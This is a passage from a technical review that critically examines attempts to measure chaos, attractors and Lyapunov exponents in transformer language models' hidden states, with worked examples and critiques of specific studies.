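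For the first layer's output, the plots consisted mainly of isolated points, as for random data. One would expect this if the hidden states are still close to the token embeddings. Two occurrences of the same token would then nearly coincide and different tokens would be almost perpendicular, so the plot would resemble a plot of repeated words. In the Gutenberg passages, only about 1% of word pairs were repetitions. If tokens repeat about as often, a fixed recurrence rate of 3% must also mark many pairs of different tokens, which would add scattered points.

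After the last layer, the plots contained many short diagonal lines of varying length. Jaca and colleagues interpret them as stretches of the trajectory that run close together for a while and then separate, as in a chaotic system. Diagonal lines are mathematically related to the rate at which trajectories separate, and some researchers estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent as one divided by the length of the longest line. However, Marwan shows a plot of white noise in which delay embedding produced a diagonal line 17 points long, the longest in the plot. He warns that only periodic motion and white noise can be recognised with any certainty by looking at a plot.

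Short diagonals in language can also have a simpler explanation, which is repeated phrases. If a text contains the same three-word phrase twice and continues differently each time, the plot has a diagonal line of about three points. In a chaotic system, a line ends because a tiny difference between two complete states has grown. Here the two contexts may have differed greatly all along, with only the newest hidden states similar. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) advises building a recurrence plot from the full state where possible, but these plots use single hidden states.

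The last-layer plots also had dense blocks along the main diagonal, where the trajectory stayed in one region before jumping to another. These jumps often coincided with a change of subject in the text. For the prompt on space travel, the model had to discuss chemical rockets, nuclear propulsion, laser sails and antimatter drives in turn. Simply following this outline would produce a block for each topic, so the blocks need not indicate a series of metastable states. Some plots had stripes or grids, which Jaca and colleagues traced to numbered suggestions and repeated templates in the answers.

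### The correlation dimension

A fixed recurrence rate discards one potentially useful piece of information, which is how quickly the number of recurrences grows with the threshold. The correlation sum is

C(ε) = (number of pairs of states at most ε apart) / (number of all pairs)

This is the recurrence rate, without the main diagonal, as a function of ε. If the states are spread evenly along a curve, doubling a small ε doubles the number of close pairs. If they are spread over a surface, doubling ε multiplies it by four. In general,

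C(ε) ∝ ε^D

for small ε, and D is the correlation dimension. Researchers plot the logarithm of C against the logarithm of ε and measure the slope of the straight part, a method known as the Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm. A chaotic attractor with fine detail at every scale usually gives a value that is not a whole number. Since any finite set of points has dimension zero, Schreiber (1999) points out that every numerical estimate extrapolates from the distances in the data to infinitely small ones, and the extrapolation can fail.

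The number of states limits the slope. The smallest value of C above zero corresponds to one close pair out of about N²/2, and the largest value is 1. If ε increases tenfold over the straight part, the logarithm of C to base 10 can rise by at most about 2 log₁₀ N. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, therefore showed that no dimension estimated over such a range can exceed

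2 log₁₀ N

and that an estimate at this limit is not evidence of low-dimensional dynamics. For 3,096 states, the limit is about 7. If the straight part covers a hundredfold range of ε, the limit is 3.5. Hong and Hong (1994), in *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, proposed a stricter requirement of more than √2 × 27.5^(D/2) states. By that formula, a dimension of 7 needs about 154,000 states, and 3,096 are enough only for dimensions up to about 4.6.

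Jaca and colleagues computed correlation sums for the first layer, the last layer and a set of random vectors. The first layer resembled the random vectors, except for the effect of repeated tokens. In the last layer, the correlation sum C rose with ε in a way they consider consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. The slope depended on the distance measure, so they treat it as a sign of structure and not as the exact dimension of an attractor. They stress that the trajectory's dimension is orders of magnitude below the 1,536 coordinates of a hidden state. But even a dimension of 7 is about 200 times smaller than 1,536, so a recording of this length would give such a result over a tenfold range of ε whatever the true dimension was.

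The comparison with random vectors is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the value of the slope. Independent random vectors in 1,536 dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so C rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow range of ε. C rises more gradually in the last layer, which shows that some of its states are much closer together than others and that the states are not independent random vectors. But many trajectories without an attractor also produce a gradual rise.

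A random walk is one of them. With steps of length one in a very high-dimensional space, two states k steps apart are at a distance of about √k. The pairs closer than ε are then those fewer than ε² steps apart, which gives

C(ε) ≈ 2ε²/N

The slope is 2, and for a walk of 3,096 steps it can hold for distances from 1 to several tens. The walk therefore appears low-dimensional, although nothing draws it back. All of its close pairs are neighbours in time, so a Theiler window of 100 steps removes every distance below about 10 and most of the straight part. Jaca and colleagues' formula excludes only the comparison of each state with itself. This could matter in the last layer, where the blocks along the main diagonal show that states close in time are often similar.

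According to *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, lengthening the delay embedding can in principle separate a random signal from a deterministic one, because the slope keeps rising for the random signal but levels off at the attractor's dimension for the deterministic one. The article adds that this often fails in practice, partly because of noise.

The regular rise of C in the last layer broke down when Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They conclude that choosing tokens randomly suppresses the chaotic dynamics. But for a given text, the model computes the same hidden states at any temperature, apart from rounding, so the difference must come from the texts it wrote.

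Those texts could differ in how much they loop. Pipis and colleagues found looping in most of the responses of a distilled Qwen model of this size at low temperature. If a trajectory repeats a cycle of p states, about one pair of states in p stays close however small ε becomes, which flattens the curve and lowers the estimated dimension. The prompts in the two studies were very different, so the rates of looping may have been too. Comparing greedy runs with and without long repetitions would show whether repeated text explains the result.

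A low correlation dimension can occur without dynamics. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* uses the measure to quantify self-similarity in language, on the reasoning that if two moments have nearly the same next-token probabilities, removing the text between them would in theory have little effect on what follows. Jaca and colleagues also applied the method to their model's embedding table, which has one vector for each of the 151,936 vocabulary entries. The table's correlation dimension was well below that of random vectors with the same number of coordinates, although the table has no order in time and no rule that takes one vector to the next.

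## Lyapunov exponents: what the growth of small differences shows

PCA and recurrence statistics describe the states a system visited, while a Lyapunov exponent measures how a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks as the same rule acts on both. The exponent therefore comes closer to testing how the system responds to a disturbance. But it is a long-run rate, and an ordinary transformer has no obvious process over which to measure it. The layers end after a few dozen steps, and tokens are discrete, so they cannot differ by a tiny amount.

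### A long-run average

Suppose two states differ by δ₀ at first and by δₜ after t steps. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (|δ₀| → 0) (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

In the long run, the difference changes by a factor of about e^λ per step. At λ = 0.1 it doubles about every seven steps, and at λ = −0.1 it halves about every seven. The initial difference has to go to zero before t goes to infinity, because in a bounded system a difference of any fixed size stops growing once the two states are as far apart as the system allows. If t went to infinity first, λ could never be positive.

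When the state is a single number, the Lyapunov exponent is the average of ln |slope| along the trajectory. The cubic map x′ = x + 0.2(x − x³) has a slope of 0.6 at the attractor +1, so the exponent there is ln 0.6 = −0.51. At 0, which nearby trajectories move away from, the exponent is ln 1.2 = 0.18. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 moves from near 0 to +1, so its average ln |slope| falls from 0.14 after 10 steps to −0.06 after 20 and −0.42 after 100. A trajectory that starts at one millionth still averages 0.18 after 50 steps, so a measurement that stopped there would give a positive exponent even though the trajectory is heading to a stable point.

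### Many directions

A state with many coordinates has one exponent for each. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian at step t, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the state alters the next state. Over T steps, a small difference is multiplied by

M = J_{T−1} ··· J₁ J₀

The singular values of M are the factors by which it stretches differences along a set of perpendicular directions. If σᵢ is the ith largest, the ith exponent is the limit of (1/T) ln σᵢ as T grows. Together, the exponents form the Lyapunov spectrum. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) relies on Oseledets's theorem to show that these limits exist. The theorem requires a fixed rule and a probability distribution over states that the rule leaves unchanged. The limits then exist for almost every state drawn from that distribution, although some may be minus infinity. The theorem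 does not apply to a stack of 32 different layers, because the rule changes from layer to layer and T cannot grow without limit.

At each step, the chaotic ring map from the earlier section on attractors doubles an angle and shrinks differences in distance from the centre to a quarter of their size. Its exponents are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 0.25 = −1.39.

Multiplying the largest stretch at each step can overestimate how fast differences grow. Suppose one step doubles the first coordinate and quarters the second, and the next step does the reverse. Each step can double some difference, but the two together halve every difference, so both exponents are −0.35 per step. Jones found the same effect in the soft-token map, a loop in which a language model reads the probability-weighted average of its own next-token embeddings. The average log of the largest one-step stretch was positive even when the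 loop settled into a cycle.

A difference can also grow for several steps before it shrinks. Take the rule

x′ = 0.5x + 10y

y′ = 0.5y

Both exponents are ln 0.5 = −0.69. Yet a difference of 1 in y grows to about 10 after one step, is still about 5 after four, and does not fall below 1 until the eighth. Matrices that behave this way are called non-normal, because their eigenvectors are not perpendicular. After four steps, the difference appears to grow at a rate of (ln 5)/4, or about 0.40, even though the long-run rate is negative.

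### Two estimators

The first estimator runs two copies of the system:

1. Run the system until the transient has passed.
2. Copy the state and displace the copy by a small distance ε.
3. Apply the rule once to both, and measure their new distance d.
4. Record ln(d/ε), then move the copy back along the line between the two states until it is again at distance ε.
5. Repeat from step 3 and average the recorded values.

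Moving the copy back keeps the difference small without changing its direction. Near +1 in the cubic map, an offset of 0.001 shrinks to 0.0005994 after one step. The recorded value is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.0005994/0.001) ≈ −0.512, which is close to the exact −0.511. Jones used an offset of 10⁻⁶, discarded 300 steps and averaged over the next 300.

The second estimator follows tangent vectors, which represent infinitely small differences. At each step, it multiplies a vector by the Jacobian, records the logarithm of its length and rescales it to length one. To find several exponents, it follows several vectors that start perpendicular. These would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth, so Benettin and colleagues made them perpendicular again at regular intervals. The first vector keeps its direction, the second loses its component along the first, and so on. The logarithms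 of the remaining lengths, taken before rescaling and averaged over time, give the exponents in order. In the ring map at θ = 0, vectors along the angle and the distance have lengths 2 and 0.25 after one step, and the logarithms of these lengths match the two exponents.

The tangent-vector method needs no offset, but it requires derivatives of the full update rule. Neither this method nor the offset method gives a Lyapunov exponent of the model if the researcher follows only the newest hidden state and leaves out the rest of the context.

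### The sign, and what it says about attraction

If the largest exponent is negative at a fixed point or cycle of a smooth map, nearby states will converge to it, but the exponent does not measure how near they must start. On other trajectories, a negative value may show only that two runs given the same input converge to each other. In the rule h′ = 0.5h + u, the exponent is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 whether u is constant or a fresh random number at each step, but with random u the state never settles.

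A positive exponent means that neighbouring states separate. Chaos requires this, but a positive exponent can also occur without chaos, as it does at the repelling point 0 of the cubic map. A chaotic set also need not attract nearby states. Suppose an angle doubles at each step (exponent 0.69) while a second coordinate follows z′ = 1.5z (exponent 0.41). A run that starts at z = 0 moves chaotically round the circle forever, but a run that starts at any other value of z moves away from the circle. Jones similarly notes that, for the soft-token map, a positive exponent without a detected cycle does not show that the set attracts a positive share of starting states, which Milnor's definition of an attractor requires.

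Researchers often do not report the exponent that bears on attraction. In the ring map, states approach the attractor because differences in distance from the centre shrink, which gives an exponent of −1.39. The largest exponent, 0.69, would be the same if those differences did not shrink. A study that reports only the largest exponent therefore has not shown that a chaotic set attracts nearby states.

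The two signs also predict different things about text. If a model settles into a stable loop, two nearly identical runs should come together. If it follows a chaotic attractor, the runs should separate exponentially but stay in the same region, so their long-run statistics should agree. The repeated passages that Pipis and colleagues counted could support only the first prediction, and diverging texts could support only the second. Someone who treats both as evidence that the model "has an attractor" has not said what result would count against the claim.

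### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the definition to layers. They displace the hidden states at layer m by a small δₘ, measure the resulting difference δₙ at layer n, and define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent as

λₘ,ₙ = lim (|δₘ| → 0) (1/(n − m)) ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|)

They add "quasi" because each layer has its own function and the number of layers is finite. Their model, which they call Qwen2-14B, has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

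The clearest numbers in the paper measure how fast the hidden states grow in length, not how fast small differences between them grow. Li and colleagues rescaled the input embeddings of "Cats are animals" to length one and tracked the average logarithm of the hidden states' length. It rose by 0.27 per layer up to layer 9 and by 0.075 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, so the vectors grew by about 31% and then 8% per layer. They report the same pattern for other inputs. Two vectors can grow at these rates without moving apart in direction.

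To estimate the exponents, Li and colleagues changed one coordinate of one token's hidden state, by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, and compared the next layer's output with that of an undisturbed run. For each output coordinate, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its change to the original change, and labelled the coordinate divergent if the result was positive. Most coordinates were convergent in the shallow layers, while the deeper layers showed marked divergence. They infer that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions.

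Dividing the result among coordinates makes it hard to interpret. Suppose a change of 1 in one coordinate produces a total change of length 10, spread evenly over 5,120 coordinates. Each coordinate changes by only 0.14, which gives a value of −1.97 at every coordinate, although the whole difference has grown tenfold. A layer that amplifies differences can therefore look convergent on the map. A positive value at a single coordinate shows that the whole difference has grown, but only across one layer.

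The exponent can also be positive only because the hidden states are getting longer. Suppose two hidden states of length 100 are 1 apart, and ten layers later both have length 200 and are 2 apart. The definition gives an exponent of (ln 2)/10 = 0.07 per layer, but the angle between them has not changed. Each block receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so the difference relative to the state's length matters more to the computation than the difference itself. The growth rate of this relative difference is the quasi-Lyapunov exponent minus the growth rate of the state's length. In the later layers of this model, an exponent of 0.075 would therefore mean that the relative difference is not growing. Li and colleagues also define a version in which the initial change is proportional to the state, but it does not correct for the state's length at the later layer.

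They also present another test as evidence of sensitivity to initial conditions. They set the smallest 5% of activations to zero at every layer, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese fell by more than 20%. But this intervention changes the rule at every step, whereas a test of sensitivity to initial conditions would make one small change to the state and leave the rule unchanged.

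The quasi-Lyapunov exponent is better described as the average gain over a stated range of layers. It can be useful for comparing layers, but it is not measured over the long run that defines a Lyapunov exponent. Li and colleagues conjecture that early layers approach fixed-point attractors and deeper layers approach strange (chaotic) ones. They say this needs further validation, which gains across a few layers cannot provide.

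Jaca and colleagues found almost the opposite order of growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They displaced one token by a finite amount and tracked the total size of the difference through the layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. A second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, behaved similarly. The two studies used different models and measured growth differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But to claim that chaos begins in the deeper layers, researchers need a measure on which the result does not reverse.

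Jaca and colleagues also computed Jacobians for the parts of a layer and found that the feed-forward and attention blocks could both amplify some difference at every layer. Normalization removes the component of a difference that lies along the state and divides the rest by the state's size, while the residual connection carries the original difference forward. They see these effects as the stretching and folding of a chaotic system. But each part can stretch some direction even when the whole sequence shrinks every direction, as the example with alternating steps shows.

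### Jacobians of the whole residual stream

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) has the most detailed measurements of growth across layers. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the complete Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so a layer rotates differences as it stretches or shrinks them. In Llama's middle layers, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above one, which would produce growth if the same matrix acted repeatedly.

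In a transformer, the same matrix does not act again, so Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. They measured how many directions carry the result with the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

The effective rank is m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, it was about 436 out of 4,096 dimensions for the last layer alone, and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers together. A small displacement of the embedding therefore affects the final hidden state mainly along a few directions.

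Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so this result doesn't show contraction onto an attractor with about seven dimensions. If one singular value is 1,000 and a hundred others are 10, the effective rank is about 1.1, although differences in all 101 directions grow at least tenfold. Products of many matrices also tend to concentrate in a few directions whenever some directions grow faster than others, even if none shrink.

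OLMo's published training checkpoints made it possible to separate the effects of training from those of architecture. The effective rank for the whole stack was about 326 with random weights and about 42 at the end of pretraining, so most of the collapse was learned. To find its source, Fernando and Guitchounts removed only the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian, keeping its eigenvalues. This raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling the non-normal part instead lowered it to 2.5. The eigenvalues of single layers are therefore a poor guide to what the stack does to a difference, just as the tenfold growth in the earlier example could not be predicted from the two values of 0.5.

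Two choices limit what can be learned about text generation from these Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each recorded hidden state through a layer by itself, without the tokens before it. Attention was therefore limited to one token, so the calculation leaves out any effect a displacement has by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. They also computed the eigenvalues from an average of 1,000 Jacobians, which can mislead. For example, a matrix that turns vectors 90 degrees to the left and one that turns them 90 degrees to the right average to zero, which would suggest that every difference vanishes. The results describe how trained layers typically transform a small displacement, and they include no long-run exponent.

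### When two texts part

For differences between generated texts, Jaca and colleagues added small random displacements to all the embeddings of a prompt, with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005. They let the model continue each version with greedy decoding, then compared the last-layer hidden states by cosine distance over windows of 16 tokens. If the process were chaotic in the usual way, the distance should at first follow

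d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

In about 90% of pairs, both runs wrote the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or even shrank, which gave a negative short-term exponent. When one token differed, the distance jumped and soon stopped growing. The remaining pairs followed various other patterns, and exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a reliable overall estimate of the largest exponent. They instead use the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens before the two runs choose differently.

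If the distance between two trajectories jumps suddenly, the estimated exponent can take almost any positive value, depending on when the measurement stops. Suppose the distance stays at 0.001 for 200 tokens, then jumps to 0.5 and remains there. Dividing ln 500 by the length of the record gives 0.025 per token after 250 tokens and 0.012 after 500, although the distance never grew exponentially.

Two runs can diverge early even if the difference between them does not grow. Suppose the displacement shifts the scores of the top two candidates by a small, constant amount, and this reverses their order in 0.5% of steps. The runs will then diverge after 200 tokens on average. Halving the displacement roughly halves the share of steps where the order reverses, which doubles the average to 400 tokens. But if the difference grew exponentially at 0.1 per token until it could change a choice, halving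 the displacement would delay the divergence by only about seven tokens. Measuring first-divergence times at several displacement sizes would distinguish these two explanations, and the factor-of-two range that Jaca and colleagues used would be wide enough.

They also converted the texts into sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate program computes from whole sentences. The distance between these vectors grew more gradually, which is expected because each vector combines many tokens. A smooth curve of this kind is therefore not evidence that the underlying process separates smoothly.

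A further experiment limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the displacement could not spread and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate windows, the runs produced the same tokens until the displaced prompt was outside the window, and they stayed identical afterward. With large windows, the prompt remained within the window and the runs diverged after a delay. Jaca and colleagues infer that attention carries the disturbance forward.

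The experiment supports that inference, and its intermediate windows also provide some evidence about attraction. Once two runs share every token that can affect the next one, they are in the same state, and the original disturbance has gone. In a smooth chaotic system, a difference would normally become very small without reaching zero and could grow again. The experiment does not show whether runs that diverge go on to visit the same set of states or have nothing in common. Their bounded distance is little evidence either way, because cosine distance can never exceed 2.

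Li and colleagues also define an exponent for repeated token generation, based on the difference between two sequences of input embeddings. With greedy decoding, taking the initial difference to zero removes the effect they want to measure, because over any fixed number of steps a small enough displacement changes no token unless two candidates are exactly tied. The sequences then differ only by the original displacement of the prompt, so the exponent is zero. If the comparison covers only the newly generated tokens, their difference is zero and the exponent is minus infinity. The exponent takes these values even for a model whose texts diverge after every displacement large enough to measure.

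### Recurrent attention near zero

A Lyapunov exponent fits better when a network applies the same layer again and again. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied networks with the update

X′ = Norm(X + η(C + Attention(X)))

X holds the vectors of all tokens, η is a step size, and C is the encoded input. C stays the same throughout, so the rule is autonomous for each input.

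Their analysis explains how normalization limits growth. If every token's vector has a length of at least R before normalization, one update can stretch a small difference by at most

(g/R)(1 + η‖J‖)

where g is the largest learned scaling factor in the normalization and ‖J‖ is the largest stretch of the attention block. A simple rotation shows why this matters. Adding half of a perpendicular vector to a vector turns it but also lengthens it by a factor of 1.118, so repeated updates give a growth rate of 0.11 per step. Dividing by the new length removes the growth and keeps the turn.

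On Sudoku puzzles, networks with normalization had exponents concentrated near zero, and the accurate ones had a largest exponent of about 0.1. Attention layers built so that an energy function always falls had negative exponents and lower accuracy. On a language-modelling task with a small training text, a recurrent attention network with 96 million parameters had a largest exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016. Its validation loss was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Tomihari and Karakida conclude that good performance is associated with dynamics near the boundary between convergence and chaos, slightly on the chaotic side.

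Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the length of training, which weakens the evidence for the link. Training was unstable for the networks without normalization and for the energy-based ones, so Tomihari and Karakida trained them for one pass through the data, compared with 100 for the main models.

The exponents also come from only 16 updates on one randomly chosen example. At 0.196 per step, a difference grows about 23-fold in 16 steps, and some of that growth could be transient. For a trajectory typical of a system's long-run behaviour, an estimate based on the largest singular value of a short product of Jacobians overstates the largest exponent on average. In the chaotic soft-token loops that Jones checked, the median excess was 0.32 per step for products of eight steps and 0.036 for products of 32. These figures come from a different system, but they are large enough to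 make the sign of a 16-step estimate of 0.196 uncertain.

Tomihari and Karakida also ran one longer test. After 128 updates, they added a little noise to the state and compared the disturbed and undisturbed runs over 10,000 further steps. They report that the distance between the runs grew exponentially while the states jumped between two clusters. This is better evidence of sensitivity than the 16-step estimate, but the two results are hard to reconcile. At a rate of 0.1, a difference grows a thousandfold in about 70 steps, and the test recorded a point only about every 33 steps. Exponential growth that lasted for much of the record would imply a far smaller exponent.

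Even a reliable exponent of 0.196 would not apply to ordinary language models, because the networks that produced it have no feed-forward blocks or positional information and can read later tokens. The exponent would show that neighbouring states separate as the loop runs, but other tests would be needed to show whether distant states end up in the same region.

### Rounding noise

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make two runs separate even when the exact rule would bring them together. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026). They displaced the input embedding by a distance ε and divided the change in the final hidden state by ε. When ε was 0.1, the ratio depended on the direction of the displacement, as the Jacobian predicts. When ε was 10⁻¹⁰, very different directions gave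 similar and extremely large ratios.

The large values came from rare jumps. Islam and colleagues moved the embedding in tiny steps and measured the ratio for each. For Llama, the median ratio was exactly zero, because most steps changed nothing, while the mean was 3.8 million on one set of 100 prompts and 8.8 million on another. The largest change they report in the final hidden state was 0.0001 on the first set and 0.015 on the second. Dividing even a small jump by a tiny step produces a huge ratio. These ratios describe an irregular response within one pass through the network, with no repeated rule and no long-run rate, although Islam and colleagues call the regime chaotic.

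Such jumps affect text mainly when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding for "The capital of France is" until the top two candidates had nearly equal scores, then tested a grid of displacements up to 10⁻⁸ in size. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens. Two greedy runs can therefore diverge at a near-tie even if they differ only in the order of the arithmetic.

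Jones gives a simple check for the effect of rounding on twin runs. If each run carries noise of relative size σ, a twin estimate with offset ε gives about

max{λ, ln(√2 σ/ε)}

A true exponent does not depend on the offset, whereas the noise term rises by 2.3 every time the offset becomes ten times smaller. For a stable system with λ = −0.51 and noise of 10⁻⁷, the formula gives:

| Offset ε | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
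|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin estimate | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 2.65 | 4.95 |

Here, a smaller offset makes a stable system appear chaotic, although it would normally bring the estimate closer to the definition. Jones found such false positive exponents in early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model in which one normalization step used lower precision than the rest. The formula is a rule of thumb, since rounding can also hide a separation or move a run into another basin. Jones therefore compared several offsets and used tangent vectors as well. In a sample of 448 settings, the tangent and twin estimates agreed to within 0.0041.

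The tests by Jaca and colleagues need a similar check. Jaca and colleagues give a rounding floor of about 0.0005 for typical activations, and used displacements of 0.00035 or 0.0004 in most runs and 0.0001 in the attention-window test. These figures are not directly comparable, because a displacement's length covers all the prompt's embeddings, while the floor applies to a single activation. The response within the layers was also proportional to the displacement, which suggests that it was distinguishable from rounding noise there. But rounding happens again at every generated token. Running the same undisplaced prompt twice, with only the order of the arithmetic changed, would show how soon rounding alone makes the generated texts diverge.

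A run that passes a check for rounding can still look chaotic because it is too short. Jones took 192 settings from one map of the soft-token loop that looked chaotic after 600 steps and ran them for 100,000. In 49 of them, the loop eventually settled into a cycle, sometimes only after tens of thousands of steps.

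## Pushing the hidden state and watching whether it returns

If a hidden state is on an attractor, it should return there after a small push, and an undisturbed run cannot test this. Suppose three systems start at 0 and follow the rules x′ = x, x′ = 0.5x and x′ = 2x, where x′ is the next value of x. All three stay at 0, so their recordings are identical. After a push to 1, the first stays at 1, the second returns towards 0 and the third keeps growing. Lyapunov exponents come closer to such a test, but they describe only infinitely small pushes, so they cannot show how large a push the system can recover from. Several groups have therefore changed hidden states directly and followed them through the remaining layers.

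### How to displace a hidden state

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save its hidden states.
2. Choose a layer, a token position, and the direction and size of the displacement.
3. Run the same text again, but replace the hidden state at that place with the displaced one and let the later layers compute from there.
4. At each later layer, measure the distance between the two runs, both in absolute terms and relative to the length of the hidden state. After the last layer, compare the next-token probabilities.
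5. Repeat with other sizes and directions, and with artificial starting states as a control.

Adding a vector to a hidden state usually changes its length as well as its direction. To keep the length fixed, experimenters rotate the state h by an angle α towards a perpendicular direction d of length one:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · d

A rotation of 40 degrees moves the state by 68% of its own length, so it is a large push.

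The measurements in step 4 can disagree because hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer. Suppose a state of length 20 receives a perpendicular push of length 10. The push is half the state's length, and the cosine between the displaced and original states is 0.894. If the undisturbed state has grown to length 100 some layers later, and the displacement is still perpendicular to it, the comparison could look like this:

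| What the layers did to the displacement | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it alone | 10 | 10% | 0.995 |
| Tripled it | 30 | 30% | 0.958 |
| Cut it to a tenth | 1 | 1% | 0.99995 |

The cosine rises towards 1 in every row, even where the displacement tripled. A smaller relative distance does affect the model's computation, because each block receives a rescaled copy of the state. But the absolute distance between the displaced and original states shrinks only in the last row.

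Measuring one token's hidden state also leaves out the rest of the state. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports swapping the last token's hidden state at layer 52 between the original and rewritten inputs in 601 pairs. Two layers later, the resulting difference missed the natural difference between the two inputs by 48% on average, because the other tokens' hidden states had also contributed.

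### Moving states around a plane

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B returns after a push, using the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They fitted principal components to hidden states pooled from all layers and laid a grid, usually 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two components. They then "teleported" the hidden state to each grid point and plotted its path over the next 12 recording points, or six layers.

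States pushed at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path. States pushed at layer 0 followed very varied paths and often ended far from it, and those pushed at layer 31 deviated even more. But in a model whose layers run from 0 to 31, a state pushed at the start of layer 31 has only one recording point left, so it has almost no opportunity to return.

The paper's abstract describes "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", and its discussion uses the term "pseudo-attractor". Both terms are suitably cautious, but "lower layers" fits the results poorly, because the hidden state failed to recover at the lowest layer and did recover at layer 23 of 32.

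The teleportation also erased whatever the original state contained outside the plane, because a point in the plane specifies only two coordinates and Fernando and Guitchounts set all the others to their average over the data. If the earlier tokens kept their usual hidden states, attention could use them to restore some of the lost information. The recovery would then resemble h′ = 0.5h + u, where a constant input u pulls every starting state to the same value. To distinguish this from a pull within the layers themselves, an experimenter could hold attention's contribution fixed or displace the earlier tokens' hidden states too.

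Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleportation may not show how the hidden state responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts. They also report recovery only within the plane of two principal components, so it is unclear what happened in the other 4,094 dimensions.

### Activation plateaus

Other experiments measure how far a hidden state can move before the model's later computation changes much. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's hidden state near the start of GPT-2 small, using ten-token texts, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed with KL divergence. For real hidden states, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For artificial states drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones,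 it rose immediately.

The report warns that there may be trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on states that never occur in practice. Another explanation, simpler than error correction, is that many small changes to an ordinary text should leave the best prediction almost the same, so a model trained to predict text well will be insensitive to many small displacements.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, moved gradually from one text's hidden state A to the other's, B, and measured

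d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

at later layers, where A, B and x stand for what the model has computed from the two originals and the mixture. For some pairs, d stayed near 0 for much of the way, jumped, and then stayed near 1. For others it rose almost steadily. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the displacement and the measurement. Freezing the output of the feed-forward blocks removed them, while freezing attention had little effect.

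Shinkle and Heimersheim used d to locate the boundaries between plateaus, and it works well for that. But d can fall while the state moves away from A. If A and B start 10 apart and x lies 3 from A on the line between them, d is 0.3. If a later layer puts x 10 from A and 90 from B, d is 0.1, although the distance from A has more than tripled. Stretching the space near the boundary is enough to cause this.

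Applying a function once can produce a plateau. For example, tanh(5x) sends 0.5 to 0.987 and 1 to 0.9999, so the two outputs are only about 0.013 apart, while outputs change steeply around 0. The cubic map with attractors at −1 and +1 would also produce two plateaus after 20 steps. The experiments compare an early layer with a later one, so they cannot distinguish a single application from repeated steps toward an attractor.

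*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that stable regions appear during training and become sharper with more training and in larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no comparable plateaus around states assembled from such directions, so real hidden states have some property that these crude reconstructions lack.

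The size of a plateau depends on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early hidden states in six models and measured the absolute distance at the second-to-last layer. Some directions represented a concept, such as gender, which they computed from pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They found the angle at which the response crossed a threshold, first for each of two directions and then for mixtures. If a and b are the parts of the displacement along two equally sensitive directions, their model of the response depends on

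|a|^p + |b|^p

At p = 2, only the total size of the push matters. With a larger p, a mixture of two directions has to go further than either direction alone. The fitted p was about 2.3 for concept directions and close to 2 for random directions and principal components. It was 2.40 for one pair, wealth and gender, so with equal sensitivities an even mixture would have to go only about 6% further, measured by the sine of the angle.

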